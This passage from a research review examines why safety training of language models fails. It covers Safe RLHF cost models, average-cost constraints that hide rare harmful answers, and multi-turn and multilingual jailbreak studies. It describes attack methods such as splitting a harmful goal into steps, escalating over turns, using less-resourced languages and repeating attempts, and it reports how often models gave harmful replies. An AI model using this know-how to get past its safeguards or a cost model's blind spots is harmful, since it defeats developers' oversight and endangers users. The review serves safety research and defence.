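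Changes in the models also affected what testers found. Partial harmfulness appears only after a model has learned to refuse, and attackers have little reason to try role-play unless a direct request fails. Some of the later failures may therefore have existed earlier, but the people who attacked Anthropic's lightly trained models in 2022 had little need to exploit them.

Running the later tests on the earlier models would help separate these explanations. Microsoft came closest when it ran its red team's prompts on Phi-3 before and after safety tuning, but Haider and colleagues broke the results down by harm category rather than by setting. A breakdown by setting could have shown whether the untuned models already failed as often in conversations as on direct requests.

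## Why does a cost model trained on earlier rounds miss these cases?

An assistant trained with Safe RLHF could still give harmful answers in some setting for three reasons. The training prompts may not cover that setting, so the cost model never scores such answers. The cost model may score them but wrongly rate them harmless. Or it may score them correctly, but there may be too few of them to push the average cost over the limit.

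Each problem needs a different repair. If the prompts don't cover the setting, developers need to add prompts that do. If the cost model scores answers in that setting wrongly, developers also need people to label such answers to refit the model. If the average hides the failure, developers need to change the constraint, because more labels won't help much. A violation rate measured on the finished assistant doesn't show which repair it needs.

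### Settings missing from the training prompts

In each round, Dai and colleagues used one set of prompts both to generate the answers that annotators labelled and to run the reinforcement learning. If those prompts left out a setting, the cost model was trained on no examples of it and scored none of the assistant's answers in it. Multi-turn conversations are the clearest case. The whole procedure used single questions, so no score for a harmful fifth-turn reply, for example, influenced the final assistant's training.

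The assistant may still refuse in that conversation, because training on single questions changes the same network that handles longer exchanges. But if it doesn't refuse, even a perfectly accurate cost model would not have prevented the failure.

### Answers that the cost model scores wrongly

A cost model is more likely to give wrong scores when developers add prompts in a new setting without refitting it, or when another team reuses a released one. Length is one possible cause, because Dai and colleagues limited each example to 512 tokens. If software cuts off the end of a long text, a harmful passage there cannot affect the score, and if it cuts off the beginning, the input may lack the request that makes a later reply harmful.

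The input may also fit within the limit but look unlike anything the annotators labelled, such as a question in another language. Reinforcement learning also changes how the assistant writes, so even familiar prompts can lead to unfamiliar answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which true quality declined predictably as an assistant moved further from its starting point. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting answers from the latest assistant in every round, so their cost models were never more than one round behind.

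### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer requires an average cost of −3 or lower, the limit that Dai and colleagues set in their second and third rounds. Answers in the settings already covered cost −4 each. In a new setting, the assistant gives harmful answers whose true cost is +6. If the new setting makes up a share $p$ of the training prompts, the average cost is

$$-4(1-p) + 6p = -4 + 10p$$

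The average cost stays at or below −3 until $p$, the share of prompts from the new setting, passes 10%. If the cost model wrongly gives the harmful answers a score of −3, the average becomes $-4 + p$, which never rises above −3, even if every prompt comes from the new setting.

| Share of prompts in the new setting | Average cost if harmful answers score +6 | Average cost if harmful answers score −3 |
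|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.0 | −4.00 |
| 5% | −3.5 | −3.95 |
| 10% | −3.0 | −3.90 |
| 20% | −2.0 | −3.80 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −3.50 |
| 100% | +6.0 | −3.00 |

With correct scores, the constraint detects the failure once more than 10% of the prompts come from the new setting. With a limit of 0, as in Dai and colleagues' first round, that share would have to exceed 40%. The stricter limit is an improvement, but the constraint can still miss a rare failure.

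The constraint can also have some effect while the average cost is within the limit, because the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ then falls but never reaches zero, since the update acts on its logarithm. At a 5% share, the average is 0.5 below the limit. If it stayed there, a multiplier that started at 1 would fall to about a third after 100 updates and a tenth after 450, using the later rounds' step size of 0.04.

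The remaining pressure may not be enough if the assistant gives up a lot of helpfulness by refusing. Training favours the answer with the higher value of $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $C$ is the cost model's score. Suppose the reward model scores a harmful answer 3 points above a refusal, and the cost model gives the refusal −4. If the cost model correctly gives the harmful answer +6, the costs differ by 10 points, and training favours the refusal as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.3, which lasts for about 115 updates. If it wrongly gives the harmful answer −3, the costs differ by only 1 point, and training favours the refusal only when $\lambda$ is above 3.

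A wrong score therefore both keeps the average cost within the limit and removes most of the reason to prefer a refusal. A correct score gives some protection, but it may not last. Once the assistant refuses in the new setting, the average cost falls further below the limit, the multiplier falls faster, and training may begin to favor harmful answers again. Real training also involves varied prompts and a penalty for changing the assistant too much, so these figures show only the direction of the effects.

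### Evidence that averages hide failures

Of the three explanations, the hidden average has the clearest experimental support. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "safety compensation", because the low costs of harmless answers offset the high costs of harmful ones in the average.

The researchers started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers had costs above zero. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer, but training with their own method reduced the number of harmful answers. They counted an answer as harmful if the cost model scored it above zero, so in this experiment the average hid failures that the cost model had detected.

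Rectified policy optimisation counts every negative cost as zero before averaging, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. In the worked example, a 5% share of correctly scored harmful answers would give an average of 0.3, which is above the new limit of 0, so the penalty for harm would keep growing. But if the cost model scores those answers −3, they would count as zero too, and the method can't help.

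*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared limiting the average cost with constraining the whole distribution of costs. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, a cost model trained on BeaverTails, and a limit of −10 on the average cost. After Safe RLHF training, the cost model rated 93% of answers to held-out BeaverTails prompts as safe, up from 55%. A version that concentrated on the most harmful part of the distribution had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but the cost model rated 97% of its answers as safe.

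These percentages are based on judgments by the same cost model that guided the training, so it may have missed the same errors both times. It is also unclear whether Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with safety labels or only on comparisons. If they used only comparisons, a score of zero would not reliably separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

An independent test showed a smaller benefit. GPT-4o-mini compared the two models' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that the researchers had not used in training. It judged the version that concentrated on the most harmful answers safer in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF safer in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The two tests measure different things, but a weak result on new prompts is unsurprising because a better constraint directly affects only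 the prompts used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) takes a third approach, requiring the limit on average cost to hold with high probability. This guards against a misleading sample of answers, but even an accurately measured average can stay within the limit despite a rare failure.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines simulated navigation and movement tasks, where a system can meet its average cost limit while a small share of attempts far exceeds it. In the navigation tasks, safe attempts either earned little reward or were too rare for training to control the worst tenth of attempts. A stricter constraint therefore can't always solve the problem, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the system sometimes produces. This may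 matter less for language models, since a safety-tuned assistant usually produces some refusals that training can strengthen.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two hypotheses about why safety training fails. Both concern the training of the assistant as a whole, whether or not that training uses a cost model.

The first reason is competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some prompts make these aims conflict. If refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text, the assistant may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Safe RLHF makes part of this conflict explicit by scoring helpfulness and harm separately, but the two scores can still favour different answers. In the worked example, the harmful answer has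 the higher combined score when the multiplier is below 0.3. Dai and colleagues similarly attributed three of their four types of failure to the tendency to follow instructions.

The second hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data is much larger and more varied than safety training data. An assistant can therefore learn to answer requests in forms that the safety training prompts don't cover, without practising refusal in those forms.

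The same reasoning could apply to the cost model, which also starts as a pretrained language model and then learns to recognise harm from a much narrower set of labelled answers. It may partly understand a language or format but miss harm there because it has never seen a harmful example in it. But pretraining could also help it recognise harm in settings that the labels didn't cover. Wei and colleagues didn't study cost models, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

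*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested its hypotheses by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of Claude. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in one test set, which were taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming work. Safety training had already dealt with these requests in their plain form, so the attacks worked because of the form of the prompt, not the harm category. This is good evidence that safety training on a subject in one setting doesn't secure it in others.

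Wei and colleagues' work is weaker evidence about the cause, because they had no access to the models' training data and inferred what it lacked from how the models behaved. Some prompts may also exploit both weaknesses at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

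Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. A larger model has the same conflict between its objectives, and it may gain abilities faster than safety training can cover them. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", where safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. Dai and colleagues' cost model was the same size as their assistant, so it came close to this standard in 2023, but it may fall short for researchers who still use it to train newer assistants.

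### What the published accuracy figures test

The most direct test would use the first-round cost model to score the answers that annotators labelled in later rounds. If it scored many harmful answers as harmless and the later cost models did not, this would show that wrong scores were part of the problem. Dai and colleagues did not publish such a test.

The three reported accuracies (95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88%) each come from testing a cost model on data from its own round. To find out whether earlier cost models miss later failures, researchers would need those models' accuracies on data from later rounds.

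Besides harder prompts, changes in the assistant may help explain the drop after the first round. Its answers may have become more ambiguous, with fewer that were plainly harmful. The cost models' accuracy at ranking two answers by harm changed little (74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17%). So the later data seem to have made it harder to judge whether an answer was acceptable, but not much harder to tell which of two answers was worse. That would be a serious weakness in Safe RLHF, because its constraint depends on the boundary at zero.

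Dai and colleagues also trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, and it classified 85.83% of answers correctly. That result doesn't help explain why a cost model trained on earlier rounds misses these cases, because the unified model learned from every round. The BeaverTails figures have a similar limit, since Ji and colleagues trained their cost model on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth.

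A cost model's accuracy on data like its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change, a problem known as underspecification. Many different scoring rules can fit the same labelled examples, and a test on similar examples can't show which of them a model has learned. Two cost models with the same 86% accuracy on single English questions could therefore disagree widely about conversations.

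Dai and colleagues released the data and training code for all three rounds, so other researchers could produce the missing results without collecting new labels. No published study seems to have done this.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Pandit and colleagues come closest to testing Safe RLHF's cost model on unfamiliar prompts. Besides their own 1,000 prompts, they used XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. The score combines suitable answers to the harmless prompts with refusals of the harmful ones. When humans judged the answers, Safe RLHF's assistant scored 0.89 and Pandit and colleagues' assistant scored 0.92. When Safe RLHF's cost model judged the same answers, the scores were 0.07 and 0.32.

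Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to individual words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, it rated a refusal as harmful, apparently because the refusal described the requested act as dangerous and unethical. If they are right, the cost model could also miss harmful answers that contain none of the words it has learned to penalise. This might happen with answers in another language, but Pandit and colleagues did not test it.

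On XSTest, human reviewers counted 179 correct refusals among the answers from Safe RLHF's assistant, but the cost model counted surprisingly few, only 14. If the cost model had rated most refusals as harmful during training, it would have taught the assistant not to refuse, but Dai and colleagues' final assistant consistently refused harmful requests. The test may have used a different text format or threshold than training did. A different format would mean the cost model failed on unfamiliar input, whereas a wrong threshold would be a measurement error.

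These errors, like those on the 1,000 answers, are mostly false alarms. If the cost model were failing to detect harm, it would rate harmful answers as safe. Human reviewers found 8 harmful answers among the 94 that Safe RLHF's cost model rated safe, and 72 among the 786 that Pandit and colleagues' own cost model rated safe, an error rate of about 9% for both. Safe RLHF's model let far fewer harmful answers through because it rated so few answers safe. The results show poor judgement on unfamiliar prompts, but little sign of missed harm, the kind of error that would explain failures in new settings.

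In another test, Safe RLHF's assistant answered 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, and Pandit and colleagues' own cost model rated 98 of the answers harmful. This suggests that the assistant failed, but doesn't show whether Safe RLHF's cost model would have rated the same answers harmful. Some of the failures may not involve a new setting, since at least one of the published examples is a plain harmful question.

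For other languages, the best evidence concerns reward models. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages and removed items that did not translate well. Each item has a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. Reward models that output a single number, as Safe RLHF's cost model does, lost more than 8% in accuracy on average compared with English, while language models prompted to judge the answers lost 3%. Accuracy also varied widely between languages. One single-number model chose correctly 75.4% of the time in Spanish and 60.5% in Greek, compared with 50% for guessing.

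On the safety items, the ten best models lost about six percentage points on average. The two that output a single number lost 3.4 and 11.7 points, while one of the prompted language models improved by 2.9. The loss therefore seems to depend on the particular model as well as its type. Some of it may reflect translation quality, which Gureja and colleagues found to affect the scores.

There is even less evidence about multi-turn conversations. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) tests reward models on two-turn prompts and finds this benchmark harder than one on general helpfulness. Combining three reward models did not improve the results. But the benchmark measures how well answers follow instructions, not how harmful they are, and two turns are too few for most gradual escalation. Meta breaks down its results for Llama Guard 3 by setting,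 but a guard model doesn't supply the training signal.

Tests that only check how a model ranks answers can also miss the error that matters most for the constraint. In the worked example, the faulty cost model gives a refusal −4 and a harmful answer −3. This ranking is correct, so the cost model would pass a benchmark like Gureja and colleagues', even though the harmful answer should score above zero. To detect the error, researchers would need human labels of whether each answer is acceptable, collected separately for each language and type of conversation.

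## Why are long conversations harder to keep safe than single prompts?

Before labelling a conversation, annotators need to know whether they are judging one reply or the whole exchange, because an earlier message can make an ordinary reply dangerous. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, has a mild example. A garage has 2.10 metres of clearance. In one version, the user has said that the vehicle is 2.26 metres tall, and in the other, 2.00 metres. The final request is the same, but going ahead is safe only with the shorter vehicle. Current models usually take the earlier message into account. Across 60 such pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3.3% of the risky versions and 73.3% of the safe ones.

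Multi-turn escalation is harder to catch because every reply may be acceptable even to someone who has read the earlier messages. Drafting a letter, adapting it for different readers and keeping a list of recipients are all office work, but together they can make up a fraud. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence for conversations, likewise argues that one partly helpful reply is rarely a violation but can show that the conversation is moving towards harm.

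Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, compared asking for a harmful goal in one prompt with working toward it over several turns. They turned harmful requests from existing test sets into plans of about four steps and had another model play a user following each plan. When the user asked for the whole goal in one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 9.85% of the time, Qwen3-4B 0.76% and GPT-5-mini never. When the user worked through the steps, the rates rose to 86.36%, 42.42% and 14.39%.

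### Scoring a reply or a conversation

Developers can score the last reply alone, each reply given everything before it, or the conversation as a whole. The table shows what each method would detect if the scorer made no mistakes.

| Failure | Last reply, read alone | Each reply, given earlier messages | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a harmful reply, then refuses at the end | Missed | Detected | Detected |
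| An earlier message makes the last reply dangerous | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Acceptable replies add up to something harmful | Missed | Often missed | Detected |

A model can give an unsafe answer partway through a conversation and then return to safe ones. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they planned to treat their own medical problems. The second reply was unsafe in 2,521 of them, and in 495 of those the third reply was safe again. A judge who read only the last replies would have passed all 495, although the user already had the unsafe guidance.

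Scoring the whole conversation detects the most but gives the least information about what to fix, because one label does not show which reply went wrong. The label also comes too late to prevent harm. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) therefore distinguishes a label for the whole conversation from a running risk score, which can raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Datasets also define the label differently. Some mark any conversation in which a user attempted an attack, while others mark only those in which the attack worked.

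*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of harm shifts during a conversation and often stops matching the representation found with single prompts. The paper did not test cost models, but one trained on single prompts may score conversations poorly for the same reason, even if it reads every message.

### MM-ART

In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) tested multi-turn conversations in multiple languages using a method called MM-ART. They started with 1,485 English opening prompts in seven harm categories. People wrote 117, two open models wrote 1,190, and 178 came from a public test set based mostly on Anthropic's 2022 conversations. After each reply, another model wrote the attacker's next message, for up to five turns.

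For languages other than English, software translated each message before sending it and translated the reply back into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the translated reply safe or unsafe. The models tested were four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. The table shows the average share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
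|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| French | 24.3% | 48.5% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% |

Singhania and colleagues give five-turn results of 40.93% in English, 48.72% in the other Latin-script languages and 68.46% in non-Latin-script languages. The last figure averages only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic lowers it to about 65.3%.

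One study found that models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one, a relative increase from 21% to 36%. The researchers excluded the two smallest Llama models from this figure because they were so unsafe. For all six models, the increase is 73%.

Longer conversations and Japanese prompts together raised the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Without the two smallest models, the rate was 21% for one English turn, 34% for one Japanese turn and 36% for five English turns. Adding the two increases would give 49% for five Japanese turns, but the measured rate was 62%, which is 195% higher than for one English turn.

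Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model in English, at 27%, but reached 65.4% in Japanese, higher than any of the six models scored in English. Meta does not list Japanese as a supported language, but the model still converses in it. Singhania and colleagues suspect that safety training data consists mostly of short English conversations. The results fit that explanation, though they had no access to the data.

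Poor translation of the prompts explains little of the gap. Success rates for human and machine translations of the same opening prompts differed by less than five percentage points, even in Bengali. However, the researchers translated all the replies by machine, so errors in those translations could affect every non-English figure.

### Repeated chances

MM-ART counts a conversation as a success for the attacker if any reply so far was unsafe. The rate can therefore never fall as the conversation gets longer, and it can rise even if later replies are no riskier than the first. If each reply independently has a chance $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in $K$ turns is

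$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 10% and five turns, this gives 41%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repetition alone can make harmful requests succeed. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, and none succeeded on a single attempt. When they made 100 separate attempts at each request, a Qwen3 model judged that half the requests succeeded at least once. A cruder test that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as succeeding at least once, although some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject.

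In MM-ART, 21% of conversations had a failure at the first turn and 36% had one within five turns. If every turn independently carried a 21% chance of failure, the five-turn figure would be 69%. The gap doesn't show that conversation made the models safer, because the 69% assumes that every topic is equally likely to produce a failure, and repetition adds less if topics differ. Suppose the models had a 57% chance of failing at each turn on 37% of the topics, and never failed on the rest. The share of conversations with a failure would be 21% after one turn, then 30%, 34%, 36% and 36%, even though the chance of failure on each topic never rose.

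MM-ART's measured curve rises most at the second turn and least at the fifth, as it would if each turn were just another try, though it climbs more slowly at first and is still rising at the end. Repetition could account for most of the increase. Singhania and colleagues could have checked this by asking each opening question five times in separate conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a similar baseline for any attack that gets several tries. When they tried each plain prompt 50 times on Llama 2, with the randomness set high, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 published attack methods had reported 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge.

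### Escalation

Dividing a harmful goal into steps does more than give an attacker extra tries. For a given average success rate, repeated tries help most when all requests are equally likely to succeed, so that case sets an upper limit. At the single-prompt rates Guo, Xu and Ritter measured, five independent tries would succeed at most about 40% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 4% for Qwen3-4B and close to zero for GPT-5-mini. Dividing the goal into steps succeeded 86%, 42% and 14% of the time, respectively. The judge may have counted as harmful some partial answers that it would not have seen in a single exchange, but the gaps are large.

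Earlier replies can also change how a model treats the next request. In MM-ART, 29% of first replies were refusals, and only 6.64% of those conversations later produced an unsafe reply (3.83% in English). More than nine tenths of the failures after the first turn came from conversations that the model had begun with a harmless answer. Singhania and colleagues think a refusal protects the model because the refusal stays in the conversation. But the model may also have refused the most plainly harmful prompts, which would have been hard to get answered anyway.

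Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, separated these explanations by keeping the final request the same and changing only the conversation history. They gave eight models 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions. The models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly. Compliance fell to 57.8% after an invented history in which the assistant had refused the same question twice, and rose to 81.0% after one in which it had complied twice. Earlier refusals therefore make later ones more likely, and earlier compliance has a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

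A conversation can also make a model more careful. When Yang and colleagues led up to a request through an explanation, a feasibility question and a limited example, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, with drops in six of the eight models. The questions came from a public security forum and a third were benign, so some of the drop was a loss of useful help.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, even if the risk per reply stays the same. To separate these effects, Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation. That share fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first, so the risk per reply rose. The attacker, a second copy of the model under test, pursued the same goal throughout.

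The decline continued even as the attacker's messages became milder, which suggests that the model's earlier concessions were influencing it. But an indirect message can look mild and still pursue a harmful goal, as Salmani and Lewis warn. They also used only two starting prompts, three open models and one automated judge. These results are good evidence that models can deteriorate over a long conversation, but the percentages may not apply to other subjects or to the strongest current models.

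### The judge's share of the result

When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the average attack success rate across all languages fell from 54.7% to 11.2%. Their manual review suggested that Llama Guard 3 missed many real violations and was reliable mainly when it flagged something. They published no error rate for either judge, so Claude may also have counted some harmless replies as violations.

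In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error. They ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers to single English prompts. A human annotator marked 48 of the answers as harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed only three of those but flagged 20 that the annotator had accepted. It may detect harm well in blunt English exchanges and poorly in translated conversations. The comparison is rough, though, because both teams changed its standard instructions and Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator.

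The eight judges produced success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to one judge and less vulnerable according to another, while the human labels showed little difference. Some judges counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others required content that could cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. A study of conversations must also state whether it counts any unsafe reply, the last reply or the whole exchange.

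### HARM, an early automated test

Llama 2's red team had tested conversations by hand. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* automated this work with a method called HARM. The researchers trained a model to imitate the attackers in Anthropic's 2022 conversations. This model then held five-turn conversations with six other models, starting from 2,000 questions.

A safety reward model scored every reply. The researchers reported the average score at each turn and a "flipping rate", the share of conversations in which the score dropped sharply from one reply to the next. A longer conversation doesn't by itself raise the average score, but it can raise the flipping rate because it has more places for a drop. The average score fell at every turn for four of the six models, including Beaver-v1, from Safe RLHF's first round. Even so, Beaver-v1 resisted better than most, as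 did Llama 2.

The measures have weaknesses. The reward model learned only from comparisons, so its scores at different turns may not be comparable. On a public test of multi-turn preferences, it picked the safer reply 72.5% of the time. The flipping rate also misses a slow decline with no large single step, which is the usual pattern of escalation.

HARM then used the failures it had found with single questions to retrain Zephyr, an open model. The retraining added 3,808 questions with safer answers to a training set of about 62,000 examples. Zephyr's scores improved throughout the conversations, although the new examples were all single questions. But its false refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts rose from 2.8% to 16.0%.

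### Training on whole conversations

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models on conversations directly. Many earlier methods for multi-turn tasks train a model only on the last reply, so it isn't trained to choose the earlier replies that lead there. MTSA scores each reply by how the conversation ends. At a given point, the assistant writes two different replies, and the attacker and assistant continue the conversation separately from each. A reward model that balances helpfulness and safety then scores both endings.

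For a conversation so far $s$, two replies $r$ and $r'$, and endings $e$ and $e'$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-\big[R(e)-R(e')\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant gives a reply, before and after the update, $R$ is the score of an ending, and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If $\eta$ is 1 and the first ending scores 0.5 higher, the loss is zero when the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's is about 1.65 times what it was before the update. A harmless-looking reply that tends to lead to a harmful ending therefore becomes less likely, which would not happen if that reply were scored alone.

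The attacker also learns, and the two models trained alternately for three rounds of up to five turns. The table compares the final Zephyr model with versions trained by HARM's method and by MART, an older automated method that uses single prompts.

| Test (share of harmful results) | Original | HARM | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own final attacker | 74.5% | 52.5% | 48.5% | 23.5% |
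| CoSafe, a multi-turn test set | 41.2% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| BeaverTails, single questions | 24.5% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 11.5% |

The first test favours MTSA, because its assistant was trained against that attacker. But the success rates of two multi-turn attacks from other researchers also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The improvement on BeaverTails suggests that training on conversations also helps with single questions.

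Scores for general helpfulness hardly changed. The effect on false refusals is unclear, because Guo, Li and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in their text, while their results table shows Zephyr's score for false refusals improving from 0.283 to 0.231. Continuing every conversation twice also costs more. Token use rose from 1,792 to 2,158, or by about 20%. (The paper gives 16.96%, which is the increase divided by the new total.)

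MTSA's attacker was most effective at the third turn, and its average harm rating fell from 3.49 then to 2.15 by the eighth. Guo, Li and colleagues say this is because the attacker could not plan that far ahead. A model that withstands this attacker for five turns may still fail against a more persistent one.

### Monitoring a conversation as it happens

As a remedy, Guo, Xu and Ritter propose TrajSafe, which uses a separate model with 3 billion parameters and leaves the assistant unchanged. Before each reply, this model reads the conversation and either does nothing or adds an instruction for the assistant. The instruction can be to ask about the user's purpose, limit what the assistant provides, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

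The monitor learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each simulated conversation:

$$0.5\,(1-h)+0.5\,s$$

The first part of the reward depends on $h$, a classifier's rating from 0 to 1 of how harmful the conversation was. The second part, $s$, rewards restraint. With a harmless user, $s$ is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and at most 0.3 if it does. With a malicious user, $s$ is 0 for no intervention and 1 for one or two, and each further intervention lowers $s$ by 0.3. If $h$ is 0.1 in a malicious conversation, the total reward is 0.95 for two interventions and 0.65 for four. The monitor therefore learns to intervene early and rarely.

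On 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios that the monitor had not seen, it performed as follows.

| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without and with TrajSafe | False refusals, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.36% → 9.85% | 8.90% → 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.42% → 0.76% | 21.23% → 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39% → 0.76% | 12.33% → 15.07% |

The strongest guard model tested on Llama 3.1 8B also read the full conversation, but it left 29.55% of the malicious conversations harmful and raised false refusals to 55.48%. Access to the whole history is therefore not enough. The guard model could only warn the assistant that a message looked harmful, while TrajSafe had learned when and how to intervene.

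The TrajSafe monitor increased the time per turn by 34%, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, while the guard model increased it by 90%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point, mostly in law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes responded to an exam question as if it were about a real patient and recommended a specialist. On malicious tasks from a different source, TrajSafe reduced the share of harmful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B from 73.08% to 15.38%.

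These figures come from simulated users, and an attacker who knows about the monitor could adapt to it. The simulated users also stayed within one conversation, as MTSA's attacker did. Someone who spreads the steps of a harmful task over several conversations would defeat even an accurate monitor if it checks each conversation separately.

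## How well does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Language is a clear case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. A model can learn enough Thai in pretraining to explain something harmful, yet never be trained to refuse in Thai.

Safety training in English also helps in other languages, because multilingual models tend to represent the same meaning similarly across languages. If a Thai request produces much the same internal state as its English version, the model can apply the refusal it learned in English. The internal states probably match less closely for languages that are rare in the pretraining text, which would explain why refusals fail more often in those languages.

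One test suggests that models can often refuse harmful requests but that requests in other languages fail to trigger the refusal. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* tested Llama 3 8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers had checked in ten languages. The model gave a harmful or incoherent answer to 21.2% of them. When the researchers also showed it the English version and told it to reason in English before answering in the original language, the rate fell to 3.75%, with no further training.

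### The gap in measured rates

Safety-tuned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes multilingual safety tests harder to build. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoided this problem by having a model replace the words that made each English prompt harmful with labelled blanks, translate the harmless remainder, and then fill the blanks in the new language. This turned 200 HarmBench prompts into a test in 60 languages. Filling the same blanks with innocent words gave matching harmless prompts for measuring false refusals.

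The table shows attack success rates on this test. The localised prompts name groups, institutions or events from the culture of the target language.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
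| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

In an English-only test, Olmo 3.1, an open American model, would have appeared perfectly safe, and Llama 3.3 would have looked less safe than it was in most other languages. GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, was safe in every language, but it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

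The English column is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 200 prompts. The translated prompts also have new words in the template blanks, so the two columns differ in more than language. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on smaller models by refilling the English templates in the same way. Olmo 3 7B failed on 1.3% of English prompts and an average of 21.5% across all languages. The gaps were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (9.9% and 15.9%) and Apertus 8B (5.5% and 10.3%).

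A model can give a useful answer to a harmful request only in a language it knows well enough, so less data in a language does not always mean more harmful answers. The results for Olmo 3 7B fit this. Its attack success rate was fairly low in French (8.5%) and Chinese (10.2%), much higher in Slovak (35.0%) and Korean (38.6%), and low again in Welsh (4.1%) and Armenian (5.4%). Languages with a moderate amount of data seem the most dangerous for this model, because it can write them but has not learned to refuse in them. Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages, had its highest rates in Amharic (31.8%) and Yoruba (26.7%).

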